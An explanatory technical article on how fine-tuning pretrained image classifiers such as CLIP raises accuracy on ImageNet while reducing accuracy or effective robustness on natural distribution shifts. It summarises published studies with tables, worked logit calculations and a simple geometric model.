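# Why fine-tuning a pretrained model can raise its accuracy on the target task and lower its robustness to distribution shift

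## What do fine-tuning and robustness to distribution shift mean here?

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. It is a standard way to get high accuracy from a pretrained image classifier. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later used on, such as images from a different camera, drawings instead of photographs, or a chair lying on its side. Loosely, a model is robust if its accuracy does not drop much under such a shift.

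Some pretrained models classify images well without any training on the target dataset, and their accuracy drops unusually little when the images change. Fine-tuning makes them better at the target task, but they often then do worse on the changed images than before, or improve on them less than expected given their new accuracy on the target task. Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, and ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes.

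### CLIP and its zero-shot head

An image classifier has two parts. The larger part turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features. The last linear layer, the head, turns those features into one score per class. Normally both parts learn from labelled images, and the list of classes must be chosen before training.

CLIP needs no such list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To cover a wide range of subjects, they looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search queries. They then trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space.

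Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) for all N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. The loss is a cross-entropy for picking the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Lowering it pulls the vectors of real pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairs apart. The team had first tried to predict the words of the caption, but this was slow. Switching from a simple word-prediction baseline to the matching task made learning about four times as efficient, judged by accuracy on ImageNet.

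After training, the text encoder can supply a head. For each ImageNet class, we write a caption such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder converts it to a vector. The 1,000 vectors are the columns of a matrix W. An image x with features g(x) gets the class scores g(x)ᵀW, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Averaging the vectors of several captions per class improves accuracy slightly. This is an ordinary linear head, except that it wasn't trained on ImageNet. CLIP with such a head is a zero-shot model, meaning that it classifies from class names alone. Radford and colleagues matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million training examples.

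A zero-shot model can also be made without training on text. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) also made one from a network trained to classify images in Google's JFT-300M dataset, by matching the dataset's classes to ImageNet's by hand.

The classifier can be written as f(x, θ) = g(x, V)ᵀW, where V is the weights of the image encoder, W is the weights of the head, and θ is the two together. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained V and, with CLIP, the zero-shot W. It then adjusts all the weights in both to reduce the cross-entropy loss on the target dataset's training images, usually with a penalty such as weight decay that keeps the weights small. Linear probing freezes V and trains only W, so a probed model computes the same features as the zero-shot model for every image but combines them with different weights. Full fine-tuning can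 change the features too.

### The five ImageNet shifts

Researchers who fine-tune on ImageNet commonly test the result on five other sets of images, whose labels come from the same 1,000 classes.

- ImageNet-V2 is a replication: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
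- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, which *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each class.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects, 113 classes of which overlap with ImageNet; its crowd-sourced images, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes them, come with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint.
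- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), consists of 7,500 photographs in 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

Some of these differences are easier to see than others. A person would struggle to tell ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet, yet Recht and colleagues found that models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. ImageNet-R looks clearly different, because the original ImageNet annotators were told to collect only photos. Three of the sets cover fewer than 1,000 classes, so a fair comparison measures in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet test images from the same classes.

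All five are natural shifts. The images came from cameras, artists and websites, and no one altered their pixels to fool a classifier. In an adversarial perturbation, by contrast, an algorithm searches for a tiny change in an image's pixel values that makes the model misclassify it. ImageNet-A is a borderline case because its images were selected for being misclassified by a particular network, but it counts as natural because the images were not modified.

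A model's robustness to artificial changes in images is weak evidence of its robustness to natural distribution shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. After correcting for overall accuracy, they found that robustness on ImageNet-V2, a natural shift, had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

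Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that improving robustness to synthetic changes does nothing for robustness to natural ones. Training a ResNet-50 on heavily distorted images cut its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed (7.9% to 8.0%). But the distortions they tried helped little with a geographic shift from shopfronts in North America to shopfronts in France. Robustness to a change of texture or style seems to be distinct from robustness to a change of place, which is a good reason to look at the five ImageNet shifts separately as well as on average.

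### The baseline line

Recht and colleagues tested a decade's worth of classifiers on ImageNet-V2. Every model did worse than on the original test set, but the ranking hardly changed, and the models fell close to a straight line when new accuracy was plotted against original accuracy. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on other natural shifts. They fitted their lines to 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00) and close for ObjectNet (0.95).

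Raw percentages are slightly the wrong scale for this. The straight-line fit that Recht and colleagues published, 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points, gives a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18%. The usual cure is the logit, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), which has no floor or ceiling and stretches the scale near both ends. On it, the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 67%. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, compared the options for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and saw R² rise from 0.984 on raw accuracies to 0.996 on logits. Their fitted line is

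logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896.

By this formula, a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should get 62.8% on ImageNet-V2, and one with 85% should get 75.2%. A gain of 10 points on ImageNet therefore corresponds to a gain of about 12 points on ImageNet-V2.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the idea to more than 3,000 trained models and to shifts that included satellite images and wildlife cameras. Using the probit, which is similar to the logit, they got an R² of 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 across 219 models. On CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of ten classes, nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing the hyperparameters or training on as little as 1% of the data moved a model along the line. Stopping early had the same effect, as networks tested after every epoch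 (one pass through the training data) stayed on the line throughout training.

The regularity has exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the shifted images come from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted slides. On ImageNet-A, the trend line bends because the dataset's makers used a ResNet-50 to filter the images. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 score near zero. Above that point, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues fitted two line segments.

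### Effective robustness, and two ways to lose it

Shifted accuracy on its own is a poor measure of robustness, since better classifiers tend to be better everywhere. Taori and colleagues imagine a model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, next to a model that scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model wins on shifted accuracy, and yet the shift costs it 14 points against 5 for its rival. Their answer is to measure how far a model stands above the baseline line:

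ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f),

where β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy a. They named ρ effective robustness. A model on the line has ρ = 0 however accurate it is. Values much above zero were rare before CLIP. On shifts such as ImageNet-V2 the standouts among their more accurate models reached one or two points, and those had trained on far more data than ImageNet.

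These terms fit zero-shot models a little awkwardly. CLIP's pretraining did not single out ImageNet, so "in-distribution" here means "from the dataset that fine-tuning will use". The line describes models trained only on the target dataset, so it may not be a fair standard for a model trained on 400 million web images.

The largest CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues studied shows what the definition adds. The accuracies below are theirs, and the predicted values come from applying the formula of Andreassen and colleagues to the ImageNet column.

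| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted for ImageNet-V2 | ρ on ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | +5.8 points | 89.0% |
| After full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | −0.1 points | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 9.2 points, so the pretrained model would have been the better choice for classifying paintings and toys. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose by 6.3 points, but the line predicts a gain of about 12 for a model whose ImageNet accuracy rises that much. The fine-tuned model's effective robustness there fell from nearly six points to zero. It is still the better choice for images like those in ImageNet-V2, but it has lost its advantage over an ordinary network trained only on ImageNet to the same accuracy.

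So shifted accuracy can fall, or it can rise by less than the baseline line predicts, as in the ImageNet-V2 column, in which case only effective robustness falls. Because the line slopes upward, effective robustness always falls when shifted accuracy drops and in-distribution accuracy rises. Taori and colleagues called the change in shifted accuracy "relative robustness" and asked that a useful intervention improve both relative and effective robustness.

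Later papers distinguish less carefully between effective robustness and accuracy under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues define a robust model as one with positive effective robustness, but they open by asking whether fine-tuning can avoid reducing accuracy under distribution shift. Andreassen and colleagues describe pretrained models that gradually lose their effective robustness while their accuracy rises on both the original and shifted test sets. Fine-tuning may therefore be described as reducing a model's robustness even when it improves accuracy on both test sets.

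## How much robustness does fine-tuning cost?

Full fine-tuning of the largest CLIP model on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy by nearly ten points and lowers its average accuracy on the five shifts by about five. The changes on individual shifts range from a loss of twelve points on ImageNet-A to a gain of six on ImageNet-V2. The loss of robustness also varies between models and depends on training choices that barely affect ImageNet accuracy.

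### Changing only the head

Radford and colleagues published the first measurement for CLIP when they released the model. They applied linear probing to their best model, fitting a logistic regression classifier to its features for the ImageNet training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equated with roughly three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy over seven shifted datasets fell slightly.

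Those seven were the five ImageNet shifts and two sets of video frames. Accuracy clearly rose only on ImageNet-V2. It fell on the other four ImageNet shifts, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and hardly changed on the video frames. Since ImageNet-V2 is a close copy of ImageNet, the team suggested that training on ImageNet mainly helps on images very similar to ImageNet's own. They could not say confidently whether full fine-tuning would behave the same way.

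They also varied the amount of training data, fitting classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 images per class. Effective robustness shrank as the number of images grew. With 16 images per class, the probed model matched the zero-shot model's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust, so a model can lose robustness without gaining accuracy. Changes to the features cannot explain this part of the loss, because probing does not alter them.

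### Training all the weights

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the probe and then trained all the weights of the same model, ViT-L/14@336px. This model is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Their full fine-tuning started from the zero-shot head. The figures are percentages, and the last column compares full fine-tuning with the zero-shot model.

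| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

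Training the new head accounts for most of the gain on ImageNet, while most of the loss of robustness comes from training the rest of the network. Going from linear probing to full fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet by one point and lowers average accuracy on the shifted datasets by four. The largest drop is on ImageNet-A, where the zero-shot model misclassifies 22.3% of the images and the fully fine-tuned model misclassifies 34.6%, about one and a half times as many.

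On ImageNet-V2 accuracy rose, but effective robustness vanished. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted gives the expected accuracy in three steps. For the zero-shot model:

1. Convert its ImageNet accuracy to a logit: ln(0.766 / 0.234) = 1.186.
2. Apply the line: 0.9225 × 1.186 − 0.4896 = 0.604.
3. Convert back to an accuracy: 1 / (1 + e^−0.604) = 0.647.

The zero-shot model's actual score of 70.5% is 5.8 points higher. After full fine-tuning, the expected 76.9% and the actual 76.8% are almost equal.

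The same calculation gives the probed model an expected accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet-V2. Its actual accuracy is 75.8%, so changing the head alone removed nearly all of the advantage on that dataset. On ImageNet-A, though, probing lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 12.3.

The picture is less bleak for the five shifts together. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted a baseline line to average accuracy on the five shifts, using the ordinary ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues had collected:

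logit(average shifted accuracy) = 0.76 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49.

Applying this line to the averages in the table gives an effective robustness of about 38 points for the zero-shot model, 27 after linear probing and 21 after full fine-tuning, so the fully fine-tuned model keeps more than half of the advantage. The 21 points are not typical of each shift, because part of the margin comes from ImageNet-A, on which ordinary ImageNet models do very badly. Still, fine-tuned CLIP is more robust on average than an ordinary classifier, even though its ImageNet-V2 result alone might suggest otherwise.

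Radford and colleagues described the probed model's advantage as almost entirely gone, but they averaged over a different set of shifts. For each shift, they measured ImageNet accuracy only on the matching classes, while the line above uses all 1,000.

### Other pretrained models

Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model and several models from Google. ALIGN and BASIC were trained on image-text pairs, as CLIP was, and the JFT model was trained on labelled images. Each cell below gives the value before and after full fine-tuning. The values in the last column are calculated with the line from Crabbé and colleagues and rounded to whole points.

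| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 → 81.3 | 58.1 → 53.8 | 29 → 13 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 → 88.2 | 74.6 → 75.0 | 39 → 24 |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 → 85.4 | 65.3 → 69.8 | 33 → 23 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 → 86.2 | 74.5 → 73.2 | 34 → 26 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 → 87.5 | 84.1 → 76.3 | 37 → 27 |

Every model lost effective robustness, but average accuracy under shift rose for two of the five, ALIGN and the JFT model. ALIGN's average rose slightly despite a loss of 6.2 points on ObjectNet. BASIC-L had the worst trade-off, gaining 1.9 points on ImageNet but losing 7.8 under shift. Its accuracy fell slightly even on ImageNet-V2. BASIC-L's results are not perfectly comparable with the others, because it was fine-tuned with a contrastive loss, like the one in CLIP's pretraining, and on only half of the ImageNet training data.

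Crabbé and colleagues studied a broader sample, fine-tuning 16 CLIP image encoders on ImageNet across five architectures and six pretraining datasets. Effective robustness fell in all of them, typically by about half. Average accuracy under distribution shift, which they reported in whole percentages, fell in eight, stayed the same in four and rose in four. Three of the four that improved had started with an ImageNet accuracy below 40%, so they still had much to learn about the classes themselves.

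The loss of robustness is easy to miss when comparing only shifted accuracies. One of the unchanged models, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-400M (a public collection of image-text pairs), had an average shifted accuracy of 56% both before and after fine-tuning. But its ImageNet accuracy rose from 67% to 80%. If the model had moved parallel to the baseline line, its shifted accuracy would have risen by about 11 points.

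The problem persists in newer models. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP 2, an image-text model that Google released in 2025. ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.5% to 82.8%, but average accuracy on four shifts (they left out ObjectNet) fell from 71.8% to 60.5%. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on ImageNet-R, 17.8 on ImageNet-A and 11.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. It rose by one point on ImageNet-V2, but effective robustness there, measured against the line of Andreassen and colleagues, fell from 4.4 points to zero, much as it did for CLIP.

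That is a larger loss for a smaller gain than CLIP showed, but the training may be more responsible than SigLIP 2 itself. When the same team added a penalty that kept the features close to the original ones, the model did better on ImageNet as well, at 85.3%. Plain fine-tuning had evidently fallen short of the ImageNet accuracy the model could reach, and a gentler version might have reduced robustness less.

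### Full fine-tuning against linear probing

Many pretrained models have no text encoder, so they have no zero-shot accuracy to compare with the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) instead compared fine-tuning with linear probing. This let them include networks pretrained with methods such as MoCo-v2, which learns from unlabelled images.

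They trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. Four were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. Others contained new subtypes of familiar categories, such as brown bears and polar bears after training on black bears and sloth bears, or satellite images from other continents. In another, a model trained on sketches was tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. For most datasets, they tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning, ran each setting three times, and chose the learning rate and stopping point by in-distribution validation accuracy. They used the shifted images only for testing.

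Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution, compared with 82.9% for linear probing. On the ten shifted sets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing averaged 66.2%. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of those ten sets.

| Shifted test set | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 60.7 | 63.2 |
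| STL (from CIFAR-10) | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes) | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| DomainNet (from sketches) | 55.5 | 79.7 |

The last three rows considerably raise the average gap, which is seven points, while the median is 4.5. DomainNet has the largest gap, but full fine-tuning also did worse there in-distribution (84.5% against 89.4%), so it isn't really a case of trading one accuracy for the other. The team suggested that DomainNet's training set of about 20,000 images was too small. Without DomainNet, the average gap is five points.

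The team tested whether better stopping would have let full fine-tuning catch up with linear probing. They chose the learning rate and stopping point for both methods using the shifted test sets, which would not normally be available for tuning. Full fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, but linear probing also improved, to 67.1%.

These comparisons don't measure how much fine-tuning changed the models' robustness from its starting level. A fully fine-tuned model can be worse than a probed one and still be better than the zero-shot model, if there is one. Probing may also have reduced robustness, as it did for CLIP on ImageNet. The seven-point gap therefore measures how much worse it is to train the whole network than just the head, and we should not add it to the losses from zero-shot accuracy or average it with them.

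### One model, three results

Several of these papers report results for CLIP ViT-B/16, so we can check how well their measurements agree. The row for Kim and colleagues comes from their 2025 paper on the StarFT method, as reprinted by Morelli and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, Wortsman and colleagues | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 49.8 |
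| Linear probing, Wortsman and colleagues | 79.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Linear probing, Kumar and colleagues | 79.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 36.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |

The two linear probes' accuracies are within a point of each other on every test set. The three fully fine-tuned models have similar accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but differ by up to 19 points on ImageNet-R. Full fine-tuning lowered this model's ImageNet-R accuracy by 6, 12 or 25 points, depending on whose run we use. In the run with the smallest drop, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose slightly.

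The starting head is one likely reason for the gap between the two lowest rows. Wortsman and colleagues began with the zero-shot head, while Kumar and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as starting from a randomly initialised one. The learning rate is another possible reason. In a separate test on this model, Wortsman and colleagues trained for ten epochs at learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two, and accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Over a wider range, increasing the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 8.

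How much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning depends on the recipe, so a figure such as "12 points on ImageNet-R" describes a model and a recipe together. The usual practice of choosing the recipe by its ImageNet accuracy can't reliably distinguish a run that loses a lot of robustness from one that loses little, because their ImageNet accuracies may be almost identical.

### When shifted accuracy rises

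Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy on shifted images, and it does so fairly predictably in two situations.

Some shifted test sets closely replicate the original, as ImageNet-V2 does for ImageNet and CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 do for CIFAR-10. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the large CLIP model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 92.5% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 88.8% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10.2. Kumar and colleagues likewise found full fine-tuning nearly ten points more accurate than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1. Most of what a model learns from the original images also applies to images collected in the same way.

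Or the zero-shot model may be bad at the task. CLIP performs poorly on satellite images and wildlife camera photographs, so there is little for fine-tuning to destroy. The table gives Wortsman and colleagues' results for the large CLIP model. FMoW contains satellite images and is scored by accuracy, and its shifted score is the accuracy on the worst region. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs and is scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

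| | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, in-distribution | 28.0 | 73.3 |
| FMoW, worst shifted region | 23.8 | 46.0 |
| iWildCam, in-distribution | 15.1 | 52.1 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 15.5 | 39.9 |

Morelli and colleagues report the same pattern for CLIP ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning raised its scores on shifted data from 18.7 to 40.2 on FMoW and from 11.0 to 35.6 on iWildCam, which makes the fine-tuned model the better choice for these tasks. However, the large zero-shot model did equally badly on wildlife photographs from familiar and unfamiliar places, and after fine-tuning it scored 12 points lower on those from unfamiliar places than on those from familiar ones.

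### A study that found no trade-off

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They evaluated 231 models fine-tuned in seven ways, including linear probing, full fine-tuning and several methods that train only a small number of weights. Most of the work concerned adversarial attacks, but they also used DomainNet to study natural shift. They trained each model on one of DomainNet's six domains, such as clip art or real photographs, and tested it on the others at intervals during training.

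Shifted accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off below in-distribution accuracy. Both dipped slightly at the end, which the team attributed to ordinary overfitting. They concluded that robustness to natural shift closely tracks accuracy and that there is no trade-off between the two. Full fine-tuning had the highest shifted accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. Kumar and colleagues saw the reverse on their version of DomainNet.

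The study's design explains some of the disagreement. All the models came from a vision transformer pretrained to classify the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21k, and each began fine-tuning with a new, untrained head. The models couldn't recognise the target classes at the start, so their shifted accuracy could only rise, and they had no zero-shot robustness for fine-tuning to damage. The 73% and 61% are also averages of the highest values reached during training, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose their stopping points without looking at shifted accuracy. The team also did not measure effective robustness. We would expect shifted accuracy to rise with in-distribution accuracy for any model moving along the baseline line, and a model on that line has no effective robustness to lose.

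## Why do the two accuracies part within one training run when they rise together across models?

The baseline line describes finished models that learned from the target dataset alone. Across those models, higher in-distribution accuracy comes with higher shifted accuracy. A pretrained model starts above the line, classifying shifted images better than its in-distribution accuracy would predict. Training on the target data moves it towards the line while raising its in-distribution accuracy, so its shifted accuracy must rise more slowly than the line does, or fall.

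### One run compared with many models

Miller and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch stay on the line throughout a single run. So although a correlation across a population can easily fail within a single member, following one model instead of many is not enough to separate the two accuracies. Whether they separate also depends on the model's starting point.

The table shows how much the paths of pretrained models differ in slope from the baseline line. On the logit scale, the baseline slope is 0.92 for ImageNet-V2 and, in the fit by Crabbé and colleagues, 0.76 for the average of the five shifts. The other rows give the slope of a straight line from each zero-shot model to its fully fine-tuned version, calculated from Wortsman and colleagues' published accuracies.

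| | Slope on ImageNet-V2 | Slope on the average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline line | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| JFT ViT-H | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| ALIGN | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| BASIC-M | 0.57 | −0.19 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| BASIC-L | −0.27 | −3.0 |

All six paths either rise less steeply than the baseline line or slope downwards. Where a path rises less steeply, both accuracies rose but effective robustness fell, as happened to five of the six models on ImageNet-V2. BASIC-L's slopes are extreme partly because its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

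Miller and colleagues tested an explanation for why a pretrained model should start above the line. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may learn patterns that help more on the CIFAR-10 test set than on a replica of it, a bias that a model that has never seen CIFAR-10 would lack. They took ImageNet classifiers, showed them CIFAR-10 images, and allowed only answers that corresponded to CIFAR-10's ten classes. The accuracies of these models fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets but still below it. The team concluded that the usual drop in accuracy on the replica comes partly from training on the target data and partly from the replica's images being harder.

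ImageNet-pretrained models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the FMoW satellite images fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, however, fine-tuned models followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning affected where they fell. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models learn from ImageNet a tolerance to changes of viewpoint that they can't learn from a limited set of wildlife cameras, but did not test this.

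### Checkpoints at every epoch

Andreassen and colleagues measured both accuracies after every epoch of fine-tuning to see how they change between the start and end of a run. They took six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from the small AlexNet to a Wide-ResNet-50-2, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and used CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted test set. They also fine-tuned JFT-pretrained Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of Google ResNets, on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. As a control, they trained the same kinds of network from random weights.

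Most of these pretrained models started with a new, untrained head, so their accuracy was at chance on both test sets and their effective robustness was near zero. Effective robustness rose as the head learned the classes, peaked partway through training, and then shrank. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 it was gone by the end of training. The randomly initialised networks showed no significant effective robustness at any epoch, so partial training alone does not make a model robust.

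Both accuracies often kept rising while effective robustness disappeared, as with CLIP on ImageNet-V2, so someone who watched only the accuracies would not notice the loss.

Andreassen and colleagues point out that the rise to a peak is partly an artefact of the measure. The baseline is close to equal accuracy at both ends of the scale and furthest below it in the middle, so a model with identical accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 13 points at 65% and 7.7 points at 90%. When they divided effective robustness by the distance between the baseline and equal accuracy, the peak disappeared, leaving a mostly steady decline throughout fine-tuning. On this corrected scale, the largest zero-shot CLIP model closes about half of the gap on ImageNet-V2, but only about 3% of it after linear probing.

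The loss also varied by shift. One BiT model lost all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and the team could not explain why. CLIP shows the same difference between ImageNet-V2 and the average of the five shifts.

Most of the BiT runs trained only the head, so their features stayed fixed, but their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 still vanished. On CIFAR-10, each of the six networks had about the same effective robustness with head-only training as with full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning reached higher final accuracy. CLIP's linear probe also lost nearly all of its advantage on a close replica.

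The two accuracies can rise together across fine-tuned models whether or not the models have kept their robustness. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports results for many linear probes of a single CLIP model, which started from different random heads and trained for different numbers of epochs. Their two accuracies were strongly correlated on most of the shifts tested. A random head starts with no information about the classes, so longer training tends to raise both accuracies. When a run starts from CLIP's zero-shot head, both accuracies are already high and can fall much further.

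### What makes the peak higher

Larger models reached higher peaks, as did models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. Peaks were generally highest with JFT, lower with ImageNet-21k and lowest with the standard ImageNet. When Andreassen and colleagues pretrained one architecture on random fractions of JFT, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 grew with the fraction and levelled off at about 32 million images. They suspect that it levelled off because every model trained for the same number of steps, regardless of how many images it had.

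The one clear exception was the smallest BiT model, which had its highest peak after pretraining on the smallest dataset. The team had no explanation for this.

Narrowing the training data can apparently reduce robustness somewhat even when the narrower dataset is not the final target. Two versions of a BiT model started from ImageNet-21k, and one was then fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet before both were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The peak robustness of the version with the extra step was about one point lower.

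Effective robustness also depended on the difficulty of the fine-tuning images. The team ranked CIFAR-10's training images with a published difficulty score and trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random ones. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness and the easiest gave the lowest, with and without pretraining. But the networks trained on hard images were less accurate on CIFAR-10. They may be more robust because CIFAR-10.1 contains more hard images than CIFAR-10, so hard training images resemble it more closely. If so, the result reflects the match between two datasets more than robustness in general.

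A model does not seem to need CLIP's text training to start with high effective robustness. A BiT model trained on JFT's labelled images, with its classes matched to ImageNet's by hand, had as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

### A geometric picture of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model in which the two accuracies follow a straight line across models and a pretrained classifier can lie above it. Two classes are equally common, and each image is a point x in a space of d dimensions. One class's points scatter around a mean μ and the other's around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier is a direction θ of length 1, and it assigns each point to a class by the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ/σ.

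The shift changes the mean to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the standard deviation by c. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

probit(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) · probit(in-distribution accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) · θ·Δ.

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c. The second depends on how well the classifier's direction matches the direction of the shift. A classifier trained only on the target data is independent of Δ, and independent directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero. With d = 100,000, b = 0.5 and c = σ = 1, it is smaller than 0.005 in at least 95% of cases. Independently trained classifiers therefore fall close to the line, whatever their accuracy.

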